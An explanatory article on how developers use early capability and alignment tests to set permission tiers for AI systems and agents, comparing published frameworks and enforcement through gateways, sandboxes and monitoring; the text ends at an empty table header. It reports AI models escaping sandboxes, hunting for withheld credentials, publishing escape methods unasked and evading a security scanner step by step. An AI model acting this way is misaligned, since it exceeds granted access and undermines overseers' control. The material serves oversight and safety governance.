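# How early evaluations are used to set permission tiers for AI systems

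## What permission tiers are and where the idea came from

A permission tier is one of an ordered set of levels that determine what an AI system may do, under what supervision, and sometimes who may use it. Developers choose a system's starting tier largely from tests they run before or soon after deployment. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic had the first usable version of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and had to decide whether employees could immediately let it run code inside the company's own systems. According to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model, a small group tested it for 24 hours, and the company then opened it to staff on February 24.

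A model that only answers questions in a chat window does damage mainly through what people do with its answers. Once it can run code, it can also delete files, use passwords it finds, or start other programs. It gets these abilities from a scaffold, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is one example. A model working inside a scaffold is usually called an agent.

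Two kinds of test inform the decision. A capability evaluation measures what a system can do when evaluators make it try. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crash in version 147 of the Firefox browser and had it make 250 attempts in all to turn them into working attacks. An attempt earned full marks only if the model succeeded in running code of its own choosing. An alignment evaluation measures what a system tends to do, including whether it stays within its instructions when it could do otherwise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists checks for whether agents work around an explicit denial, attack computers outside their task, or hide from the user an obstacle that kept them from finishing. OpenAI concedes that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, so these tests are proxies for its behavior elsewhere.

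Either kind counts as an early evaluation when it takes place during training, before first use or in the first days of use, and its result sets the starting tier. Evaluators often test a snapshot, a version of the model saved during training. Anthropic tests several snapshots of each model and bases its final judgement of the model's capabilities on both the release candidates and the trend across training.

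### Two scales that run in opposite directions

Capability tiers rank systems by what they are able to do, so a strong result on a capability test moves a system to a higher tier with stricter safeguards. These may include filters on dangerous requests, a shorter list of users, or better protection for the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a thief would need to run a copy. Trust tiers rank systems by evidence of how they behave. A strong result on an alignment test moves a system to a higher tier with wider permissions, such as more tools, longer runs without a human checking, or access to live systems.

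The best-known published schemes, from Anthropic and OpenAI, use capability tiers. Trust tiers are more often a working practice than a published scheme. Anthropic's hold on Mythos Preview was a simple example, with a single step between use by a small testing group and general use by staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes something close to a trust scheme with more steps: developers contain a model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, test its alignment and monitor it closely during internal use, and guard against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders have access.

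Mythos Preview is high on both scales. It was the first frontier model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. By nearly every measure Anthropic had, it was also the best-aligned model the company had released, with behaviours related to deception down by more than half from its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. The company explains this by analogy with mountain guides. A seasoned guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the seasoned guide for harder climbs, and the added danger can outweigh the added care.

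The arithmetic behind the analogy is simple. Roughly, the expected harm from a system's own conduct is

$$\text{harm} = \text{chances to misbehave} \times \text{rate of misbehaviour} \times \text{damage per lapse}.$$

Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but each lapse does three times the damage. If both models have the same number of chances to misbehave, expected harm rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). The number of chances will probably rise too, because people give a reliable model more work and watch it less. Anthropic's employees did this with Mythos Preview, giving it wider access and fewer human check-ins than earlier models.

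A single score isn't enough to decide what such a model may do. A committee might score capability and trustworthiness from 0 to 10 and subtract the first from the second. A highly capable, well-behaved system that scores 9 on both would then net zero, and so would a clumsy, erratic chatbot that scores 2 on both. The capable system needs guarded weights and restricted outside access however well it behaves, because a thief or a determined user may be able to remove the good behaviour. Anthropic (2024) adopted that assumption in its safety policy and required capability tests on versions of a model without its safety training. The system's developer might still reasonably let it work internally for hours with light supervision. The chatbot needs little protection from theft but shouldn't have access to a production database. Weighting the two scores differently would only change which systems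 tie, because capability and trustworthiness matter for different permissions.

Anthropic's decisions about Mythos Preview split in a similar way. Its staff used the model widely, while only a small number of outside partners got access, for defensive security work. Anthropic says its formal scaling policy did not require this restriction, so a major decision about who could use the model came from judgement outside the company's elaborate tier scheme.

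### What exactly receives a tier

A scheme can assign a permission tier to a model, to one snapshot of it, or to a configured agent (a model with its scaffold, tools and credentials). People tend to talk as if the tier belonged to the model, which causes problems.

Mythos Preview shows how much snapshots of a model can differ. All the severe incidents Anthropic reports for it involved earlier versions, which predated some of the most effective changes to its training. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic saw no misbehaviour that severe from the final version, though milder recklessness persisted. A tier based on the early version's conduct would have been too strict for the final one.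 A tier based on an early version can also be too lenient, since further training can make a model more capable or worsen its habits.

One remedy is to specify exactly which model snapshot is being cleared. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong forum post, annawang (2026) proposes that developers file a hash of each snapshot with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, so any further training produces a different one. No one could use that snapshot internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days had passed. However, developers save snapshots continually, and each one would need its own waiting period. In a looser version that annawang also describes, the waiting period starts from any snapshot "sufficiently similar" to the one that goes into use, but someone has to decide what counts as similar.

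The configured agent matters because the same model weights can do very different things in different surroundings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent as a compound software system that includes one or more models and acts within an environment. The essay distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its power to affect things, using the example of an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised, which has little power and a great deal of autonomy. Another agent might have many tools but stop for approval before each important step. The essay proposes certificates that cap an agent's autonomy for one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer adds a tool that can alter a database, or moves the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, the certificate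 lapses until the developer renews it.

Capability tiers cope with this problem better than trust tiers do. In a capability evaluation, evaluators try to bring out the most the model could do in any realistic setup, including with scaffolds, expert prompts and extra training. This is called elicitation, and if it succeeds, the result also covers weaker setups. Good conduct has no equivalent maximum to measure. An agent that behaved well with read-only access has given little evidence about what it will do with an administrator's password, because it never had the chance to misuse one. Early versions of Mythos Preview searched computer memory for credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in several cases found them. An accurate description of a configured agent would therefore have to include any credentials it could reach, even those nobody meant to grant.

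Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model as on the model itself. One example is whether a company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. On that view, two companies running identical agents could have good reason to put them in different tiers.

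### From biosafety levels to AI agents

The numbered levels come from biology, where each biosafety level specifies the precautions that laboratories must take when handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels and published them in September 2023 as part of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Anthropic credited the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, with first suggesting policies of this type. Anthropic also described each level as an if-then rule that requires certain protections if a system shows certain dangerous capabilities.

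ASL-1 covered systems that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess, and carried no requirements. Anthropic placed its best model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, which covered systems with early signs of dangerous abilities that were still too weak or unreliable to matter much. ASL-3 applied if access to a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if the model showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic committed to pausing scaling or delaying release whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to put the matching protections in place.

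The policy used "ASL-3" mainly as the name of a set of safety measures, as in biology, and only colloquially for a model that needed them. Calling something "an ASL-3 model" therefore means that Anthropic thinks it must apply those measures to it. Anthropic acknowledged at the outset that the analogy was weak at the higher levels, because the higher ASLs dealt with systems that nobody had built, while the highest biosafety levels deal with pathogens that people have studied. It therefore left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

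OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a test version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. Each model received two ratings in each area, one before safeguards and one after. A high or critical rating before safeguards required tighter security against theft. OpenAI would release only models rated medium or below after safeguards. Adding safeguards could therefore lower a model's second rating enough to permit release, whereas under Anthropic's ASL scheme each level required certain safeguards, and adding them did not lower the level.

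Both companies have since reworked these designs. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to two thresholds, High and Critical. Anthropic has stopped using ASL as a name for thresholds, though it keeps the term for groups of existing protections. Anthropic (2026) says it made the change partly because levels fixed in advance proved far more ambiguous than it had expected, and when some models came close to a threshold, no one could establish whether they had crossed it.

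Trust tiers have a separate origin in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, where levels of automation describe how much of a task the human still does. The Knight essay, which belongs to this tradition, defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs all the work to an observer who can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. In its scheme, designers choose the level, so even a very capable agent can be required to ask before every step.

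The two traditions were largely separate in 2023, when language models were essentially chat interfaces, as Anthropic recalls. OpenAI's original framework did rate autonomy, but as a dangerous capability to monitor, alongside hacking. Models have since learned to browse the web, operate computers and carry out long tasks alone, so a developer must now decide, starting before release, what the system itself may access as well as who may use it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened network access and permissions across its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing.

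### The four working parts

A complete tier scheme of either kind has four parts: permissions, a test, an assignment rule and a revision rule. The permissions are what each tier allows, forbids and requires. For example, under the 2023 ASL scheme, ASL-3 required security strong enough that attackers without state backing would be unlikely to steal the model's weights.

A test used to set a permission has to provide evidence relevant to that permission. A model's score on a biology exam helps somewhat in deciding who should have access to the model, but hardly at all in deciding whether the model should have the password to a company's servers.

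The assignment rule turns a result into a tier, and it must also cover unclear results. Anthropic's 2024 policy used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stricter safeguards. If staff could not show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, the company would act as though it had. The equivalent default in a trust tier is to keep permissions narrow until there is enough evidence to widen them. annawang's proposal relies on whether ten days have passed, which is easy to check but doesn't in itself show that a model is safe.

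The revision rule governs promotion and demotion, which widen or narrow a model's permissions after the first assignment. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a model to drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if society's defences improved or the dangerous information became widely available. The company could not count information that had spread through competitors' language models, for fear of a race to the bottom. A developer can also demote a model after seeing how it behaves in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after limited use revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed.

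## What each tier allows and how the limits are enforced

A permission tier combines settings that a developer could also adjust one at a time. Three of them are the tools an agent can call, the networks it can reach, and the credentials and data it can access. An agent that holds a database password, for example, can do whatever the password permits. The others are how long the agent may run, how closely anyone monitors it, whether a person must approve an action before it happens, how many people can use the system, and whether anyone can undo what it does.

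*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing work to AI agents, calls for stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, executing a trade or deleting a database, than for reversible ones, such as drafting an email. It also says that tasks whose results are hard to check, such as open-ended research, need either an agent that people already have reason to trust or expensive oversight.

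Developers change these settings separately. When OpenAI (2025) launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, each task ran in its own sandbox on a remote server, with no internet access once setup was complete. Codex could edit files and run commands there, and the user could inspect the result before taking it out of the sandbox. Eighteen days later, according to an update in OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), users could give Codex internet access while it worked. The same update widened a second setting by opening Codex to subscribers on another plan.

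Permissions also interact, which is the best practical reason for grouping them into tiers. If an agent can both read confidential code and reach the internet, a single malicious web page might be enough to make it leak the code. An agent with only one of these permissions has either no confidential code to leak or no easy way to leak it. A company that approved the two permissions separately could miss this risk.

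### Three published ladders

OpenAI's account of frontier risk, published in November 2026, describes three stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move to the next one. In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model can do on its machine, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. In internal deployment, employees can connect a model to more of the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use the model.

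OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring at first, when it knows least about a model's alignment. As access widens, it relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Each promotion therefore shifts some of the protection from barriers that engineers can inspect to good behaviour that they can only sample through tests, so a mistaken alignment result matters more at each stage.

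The five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* work differently. They hold the agent's model, tools and environment fixed and change only the user's role. The essay's running example is an agent that helps to research the use of generative AI in the United States:

- **Operator:** the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help with a search or a piece of code.
- **Collaborator:** the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it.
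- **Consultant:** the agent plans and acts, while the user gives feedback and direction but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
- **Observer:** the user can read the logs and shut the agent down.

A system can be high on one of these ladders and low on the other. In a large training run, people can't approve each action, so the agent has roughly observer-level autonomy, while OpenAI keeps its access to a minimum. The essay suggests that full autonomy may be justified in a closed environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. It also warns against reading too much into the difference between the top two levels, because an agent that can earn money alone poses similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval.

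In a third type of ladder, agents earn permissions through their performance on the job. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry nonprofit, names its levels after job titles. An Intern can read data and write reports but can't change anything. A Junior proposes actions and carries them out once a person approves. A Senior acts within set limits and notifies people afterwards, and a Principal runs its own domain and refers only unusual cases to people. An agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior, so it can't become a Principal in under 14 weeks. Promotion also requires good performance, a security audit, measurable business value, a clean incident record and sign-off from the people responsible. The Alliance has since built the framework into a broader governance scheme, described in *Operationalizing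 the Agentic Control Plane* (2026).

One criterion for promoting a Junior agent to Senior is that people accept more than 95% of its recommendations. This rate alone can't distinguish a reliable agent from a careless reviewer, because a tired reviewer who approved everything would produce a rate of 100%. The Alliance itself lists approval fatigue among the main risks at the Junior level. Its one case history, about an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent passed the 95% mark within a month, has the same problem. A company could check its reviewers by including some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many they caught.

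*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), promotes a faster version built on AWS products. It has four tiers, from T1, where an agent can only read and list, to T4, where it has full access and people audit its work afterwards. A score from 0 to 100, calculated over the agent's last 50 actions, determines the tier. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. An agent with zero for safety and full marks on everything else would still score 80, which is in the 71–90 band for T3 ("Trusted"). To prevent this, AWS sets a separate minimum for safety, and an agent that falls below it moves down immediately. AWS gives no results from customers who have used the scheme, so its benefits are not yet demonstrated.

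Every new agent in the AWS scheme starts at T1, whatever its test results. Early tests determine only whether the agent enters service, and a single unauthorised tool call during adversarial testing blocks its release. Promotion to higher tiers depends on its record in service, so the agent is less useful while it builds that record. Each promotion also brings new uncertainty about how the agent will behave, because it gains a power it has never held.

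### A coding agent in four tiers

Suppose a software company uses an agent to fix bugs and sorts the agent's permissions into four tiers.

| | Tier 0: sandbox | Tier 1: read-only | Tier 2: approved changes | Tier 3: unattended changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Edit and run files in a disposable copy | Search and read code | Propose changes | Make and release changes |
| Network | None | Internal code server | Internal code and test servers | Internal servers, including live ones |
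| Credentials and data | Sample code, no passwords | Read-only key to internal code | Key to a draft area | Keys to live systems |
| Undoing a mistake | Delete the sandbox | Impossible after a leak | Reverse the change once someone notices | Often slow or incomplete |
| Human approval | None | None | Every change | None for routine changes |
| Monitoring | Logs and escape alerts | Alerts on unusual reading | Reviewer and alerts | Continuous, with automatic stops |
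| Duration | One hour | One task | One task | Several days |
| Users | Testing team | A few developers | All developers | All developers |

At Tier 0, the worst single failure inside a working sandbox costs some computing time and produces a wrong answer.

At Tier 1, the agent can't change anything, but it could leak the company's entire code base, along with any passwords programmers had left in it. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the possible damage from an Intern as limited to disclosure, incorrect analysis and wasted resources. This understates the risk for a code base, because anyone who obtains a leaked password may be able to change or delete things the agent could only read about. The agent itself might use the password if it can reach the system that the password opens.

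The worst failure at Tier 2 is a harmful change that a reviewer approves and the company ships. A security hole introduced this way could go unnoticed for months. Approval helps only if the reviewer reads and understands the change. If the agent proposes 40 changes a day and a careful review takes 20 minutes, the company needs more than 13 hours of reviewing a day. Tomašev and colleagues compare this limit on review to the "span of control", the number of workers one manager can oversee effectively. A company would need to know how many agents an expert can supervise without excessive fatigue or too many errors.

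A Tier 3 agent could delete the live customer database and its backups, or release a faulty update to every customer at once. Either could cost more than the agent had ever saved, and might put a small company out of business. Telling people afterwards helps only if they can respond faster than the damage spreads. Caps on the size and rate of actions, which the Cloud Security Alliance also requires, are more dependable. If each release can reach only 1% of customers for a set period, one bad release can harm at most 1% of them during that period, however badly the agent behaves.

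Some products combine tiers. The original Codex worked under roughly Tier 0 conditions, and the user then reviewed its changes, as at Tier 2.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

An instruction to leave the live database alone works only if the agent follows it, and the limit matters most when the agent doesn't. The agent might misread the instruction, give more weight to finishing the task, or follow a contrary instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document (prompt injection).

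The AWS design therefore puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. The gateway checks every call against written policies and refuses anything that no policy permits. A single prohibition overrides any number of permissions. The gateway also hides blocked tools, since an agent is unlikely to call a tool it has never seen. AWS also runs quick checks inside the agent's own process, such as checks for known attack phrases, but treats them only as a first filter. OpenAI's system for halting research jobs follows the same principle. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the system acts on the servers that generate the model's output instead of relying on each project's code.

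A mathematical argument also supports outside enforcement. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) prove in *SoK*, a survey of security research on AI agents, that no program can examine an arbitrary agent in advance and always determine correctly whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. In their proof, an agent simulates another program and deletes the system's files if and only if that program eventually finishes. A perfect checker for agents could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case.

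The paper concludes that fixed permissions fail, but its proof supports a narrower claim. The proof covers all possible agents, including perverse ones, so it doesn't prevent a developer from learning a great deal about a particular agent through testing. It also doesn't count against a gateway, which can refuse an attempt to delete the files without having to predict whether the agent will ever make one. The proof is better read as a reason to enforce limits while the agent is in use rather than rely only on inspecting it beforehand.

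Even with good enforcement, an agent may have more access than its current work requires. Task-scoped permissions cover only the files or records that a particular task involves, and just-in-time permissions exist only while the agent needs them. Suppose a Tier 3 agent has to write to the live database for ten minutes a day. Replacing its standing password with one that works only for those ten minutes cuts the time available for misuse by more than 99%. The agent can still do just as much damage during those ten minutes. And if software grants every request automatically, an agent under an attacker's influence can get access whenever it requests it.

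The Cloud Security Alliance applies the task-scoped rule at every level and says a Principal can request temporary extra privileges. When one agent passes work to another, AWS's gateway applies the lowest tier in the chain, so an agent on probation can't get a more trusted one to do what it isn't allowed to do itself.

### Testing the sandbox

Failures at Tier 0 do little harm only if the sandbox is sealed. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes how, in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got past restrictions meant to isolate them from the internet. They then accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The company in the example above would have placed these agents at Tier 0, but they took unapproved actions on live systems that belonged to someone else, a kind of harm it would expect only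 from Tier 3.

OpenAI responded by pausing work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it later restored a more limited way to run code and assessed workloads one by one before allowing them to resume. It also reduced standing privileges, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers.

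The sandbox failed again on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a gap in its network restrictions. CIOL reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and that a person acknowledged it roughly three minutes after that. The training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert because staff were confused about whether the monitoring system should have stopped it automatically. In August, OpenAI had set a 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm before pausing suspicious activity by its more capable models. After the September breach, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

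OpenAI also ran its newer monitoring system on the recorded activity from July. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert around 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the monitoring, and a replay can't show how quickly people would have acted on the alert, which was the weak point in September.

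A developer should therefore seek evidence that a sandbox contains the agent inside it. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape their boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. The software company in the example could run a smaller version of this test before relying on Tier 0. It would need to repeat the test for each more capable model, because a sandbox that contained one model may not contain its successor.

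### Permissions for agents or for actions

Shi and colleagues also raise an objection that applies to any tier an agent keeps from one day to the next. An agent can become less trustworthy mid-task, for instance by reading a document an attacker has tampered with, while its permissions stay the same. The same permission can also serve very different purposes. An agent allowed to read email can use that access to summarise a meeting or to collect password-reset links.

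They propose deciding action by action, and allowing an action only if

$$\frac{T_B \times T_I}{R_P} \geq \theta.$$

Here $T_B$ is trust in the information the agent is working from, $T_I$ is trust in its plan, $R_P$ is how destructive the action could be, and $\theta$ is the required safety margin. In practice, the system uses two thresholds. It allows actions above the higher one, refers those between the two to a person for a decision, and blocks those below the lower one and raises an alert.

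Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 1, and the coding agent is about to edit a test file, with a risk of 0.2. If trust in its information is 0.9 and trust in its plan is 0.8, their product divided by the risk is 3.6, and the edit goes ahead. If the agent has just read an unfamiliar web page and trust in its information drops to 0.3, the ratio falls to 1.2 and a person has to decide. Deleting a database, with a risk of 0.9, would give a ratio of 0.8 at the original trust levels, so the system would block it.

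This rule accounts for changes that a fixed tier would miss, but someone has to supply the numbers. Trust in a plan is especially hard to estimate. A company would probably use another AI model to estimate it, and an attacker might fool that model too.

The two approaches are compatible if the tier sets a ceiling and action-level rules operate beneath it. AWS already combines them. An agent's tier determines which tools it can see, and the gateway evaluates each call, including the details of the request. The ceiling limits the damage when an action-level judgement is wrong. Even if the system places far too much trust in a Tier 1 agent's plan, the agent has no key that would let it change the code.

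A ceiling also helps against harm that builds up over many steps. In one of the incidents that led OpenAI to pause its model for long tasks, the model got around a security scanner through steps that could each look acceptable on their own. The model wrote in its reasoning that the steps were meant to get around the scanner. Shi and colleagues recognise the same weakness in permission checks that cover only the next step, since listing the files in a folder is harmless but may be the first step towards deleting them.

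The objection is stronger at the higher tiers. A Tier 0 agent in a sound sandbox can do so little that there is almost nothing for action-level rules to restrict. The Tier 3 ceiling permits nearly every action that could seriously hurt the company, so most of the protection has to come from rules on individual actions, caps on total damage, and monitoring of the whole sequence of steps.

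## How capability tests place a model in a tier

A limit on permissions helps only if the developer applies it to the right systems. Developers assign a model to a capability tier by testing it against a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists such thresholds as a common element of twelve developers' published policies.

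### From a feared harm to a set of safeguards

The procedure begins with choosing a harm to track. OpenAI tracks a type of harm only if AI could plausibly lead to it, evaluators can measure the ability involved, and people couldn't already cause the same harm with older tools, such as those of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, and severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

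Developers disagree about which harms belong on the list. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025 because the risks didn't fit its conditions. Five months later, Google added a level for harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). A very persuasive model could therefore trigger stricter safeguards at Google but not at OpenAI, even with identical test results.

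The next step is to describe the ability that would make the harm possible. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does this by tracing the main routes from a model to severe harm, then looking for the smallest set of abilities a model would need. For biological and similar weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set the threshold at significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI compares a model's help with what a novice could get from the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because each new model might add only a little to what the previous year's chatbots could do, so comparing it only with recent models might never show it crossing the threshold.

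Evaluators then need tests, which would ideally separate models that have the ability from those that don't. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of a biological agent, and include questions about fixing problems in laboratory work. A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer such questions is unlikely to get a novice through the work, but even a model that answers them well might fail to, because the novice also needs manual skill and judgement.

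Evaluators try to elicit the model's full ability, since weak elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the highest settings and the best available scaffolds. If it plans to release the weights, it may also train the model further, as outsiders could. It still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better methods.

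Comparing the result with the threshold takes judgement, because the threshold is a description and the result is usually a number. OpenAI decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, considers the model's scores along with other evidence. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it hasn't, or that more research is needed. If the model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI must apply the safeguards for that threshold.

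### Cheap tests and safety buffers

The most realistic tests are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial of biological risk and found that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Developers therefore run quick automated tests on each new model and save expert reviews and laboratory studies for those that score worryingly well.

Suppose 1,000 models take a quick test and 100 of them have a dangerous ability. The test is easy, so 99 of those 100 pass, but so do half of the 900 harmless models. Of the 451 models that fail, only one is dangerous, so a model that fails is very likely harmless. Of the 549 that pass, 99 are dangerous, or 18%. A pass is therefore a good reason to run a more thorough test, but not enough for a final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations, says that some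 tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold but can't establish that it has.

Quick tests stop being useful as a filter when every new model passes them. Anthropic has roughly reached this point in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though these results don't prove that the risk is high.

Developers also set an alert below the threshold itself. This safety buffer allows for progress between tests and for ability that evaluators failed to elicit. In simplified form,

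$$\text{alert} = \text{threshold} - \text{expected gain before the next test} - \text{margin for missed ability}.$$

If a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some scale, models gain up to 15 points between tests, and evaluators may underestimate a model by 5, the alert should be set at 60, leaving a 20-point buffer. If progress rises to 25 points between tests, the developer must lower the alert to 50 or test more often. Google says it may run its "early warning evaluations" more often or adjust its alerts if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

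Google can also reset an alert after a model triggers it, if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable. This is reasonable if the original alert was too cautious. But a company that wanted to avoid the cost of new safeguards could do the same, and outsiders could tell the difference only if it published its reasons.

### Anthropic's procedure in 2025 and its replacement

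Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested fully. A model met this standard if its performance in risky subjects had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would produce, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding had accumulated. Anthropic used elapsed time for the second condition because it had no good way to measure those improvements directly. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing unless the executive in charge of the policy asked for it.

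The fourfold limit also served as a buffer. If a model tested just below a threshold, the executive could restrict further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger protections were ready.

A model that met the standard went through a comprehensive assessment, which Anthropic aimed to finish within about a month. Staff had to map the likely routes to harm and argue that they had missed no important one. They had to provide strong evidence from tests that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that poor scores didn't come from faults in the tests. They also had to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't get useful results from the model. They then made an informal forecast of how much its scores would rise with further training and better elicitation before the next full assessment.

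Anthropic used all this work to make the case that the model had *not* reached a threshold. If the case failed, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 protections and run a follow-up assessment against the next thresholds to confirm that the model didn't need ASL-4. Without the follow-up, a model that needed ASL-4 protections would have received only ASL-3 protections.

The required protections depended on which threshold a model reached. A model that could help novices with weapons required the ASL-3 security standard, to prevent theft of its weights, and the ASL-3 deployment standard, to prevent misuse. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required the security standard and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. If the protections weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures, such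 as switching to a weaker model for dangerous subjects. If those weren't enough, it would withdraw the model or, for a security failure, delete the weights.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set no threshold for cyber attacks. Anthropic committed only to continuing assessment and said it would consider tiered access or phased release for models with advanced hacking abilities. It later took a similar approach with Mythos Preview.

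Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, uses capability tests as part of a broader argument about risk instead of using them to move a model between numbered levels. Anthropic's main judgement now appears in a Risk Report, which it plans to publish every three to six months. Each report explains what the models can do, how they might cause harm, which protections are active, and how large the overall risk is. The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 remain in place.

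Anthropic also separated the safeguards it plans to adopt alone from those it recommends for the whole industry, and withdrew its earlier commitment to pause when protections fell behind. It argues that a single company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place, and cites as an example a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers isn't currently possible.

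The new approach suits uncertain results better, because staff can describe a doubtful case without having to assign it a level. It is also harder to enforce, because an outsider could check whether Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to a model but would have no comparable threshold for checking a judgement that overall risk is acceptable.

### High, Critical and Google's capability levels

OpenAI still uses named levels. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route with no clear precedent. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise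 and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The levels also differ in when the safeguards begin. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. For a Critical model, it requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. An unreleased model that can break into well-defended systems might still attack OpenAI's own infrastructure.

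Version 3.1 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, from April 2026, has two kinds of capability level. Critical Capability Levels mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. The newer Tracked Capability Levels mark less extreme but still significant risks, and so far cover weapons, AI research and misalignment. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. It assesses a later version of the model only if that version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk.

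When a model reaches a critical level, Google also reviews a safety case, a detailed argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to a manageable level. Version 3.1 of Google's framework also raises the security standard for misuse risks. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk explains that the new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers without state backing.

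| | Anthropic, ASL-3 (version 2.2) | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google, Critical Capability Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
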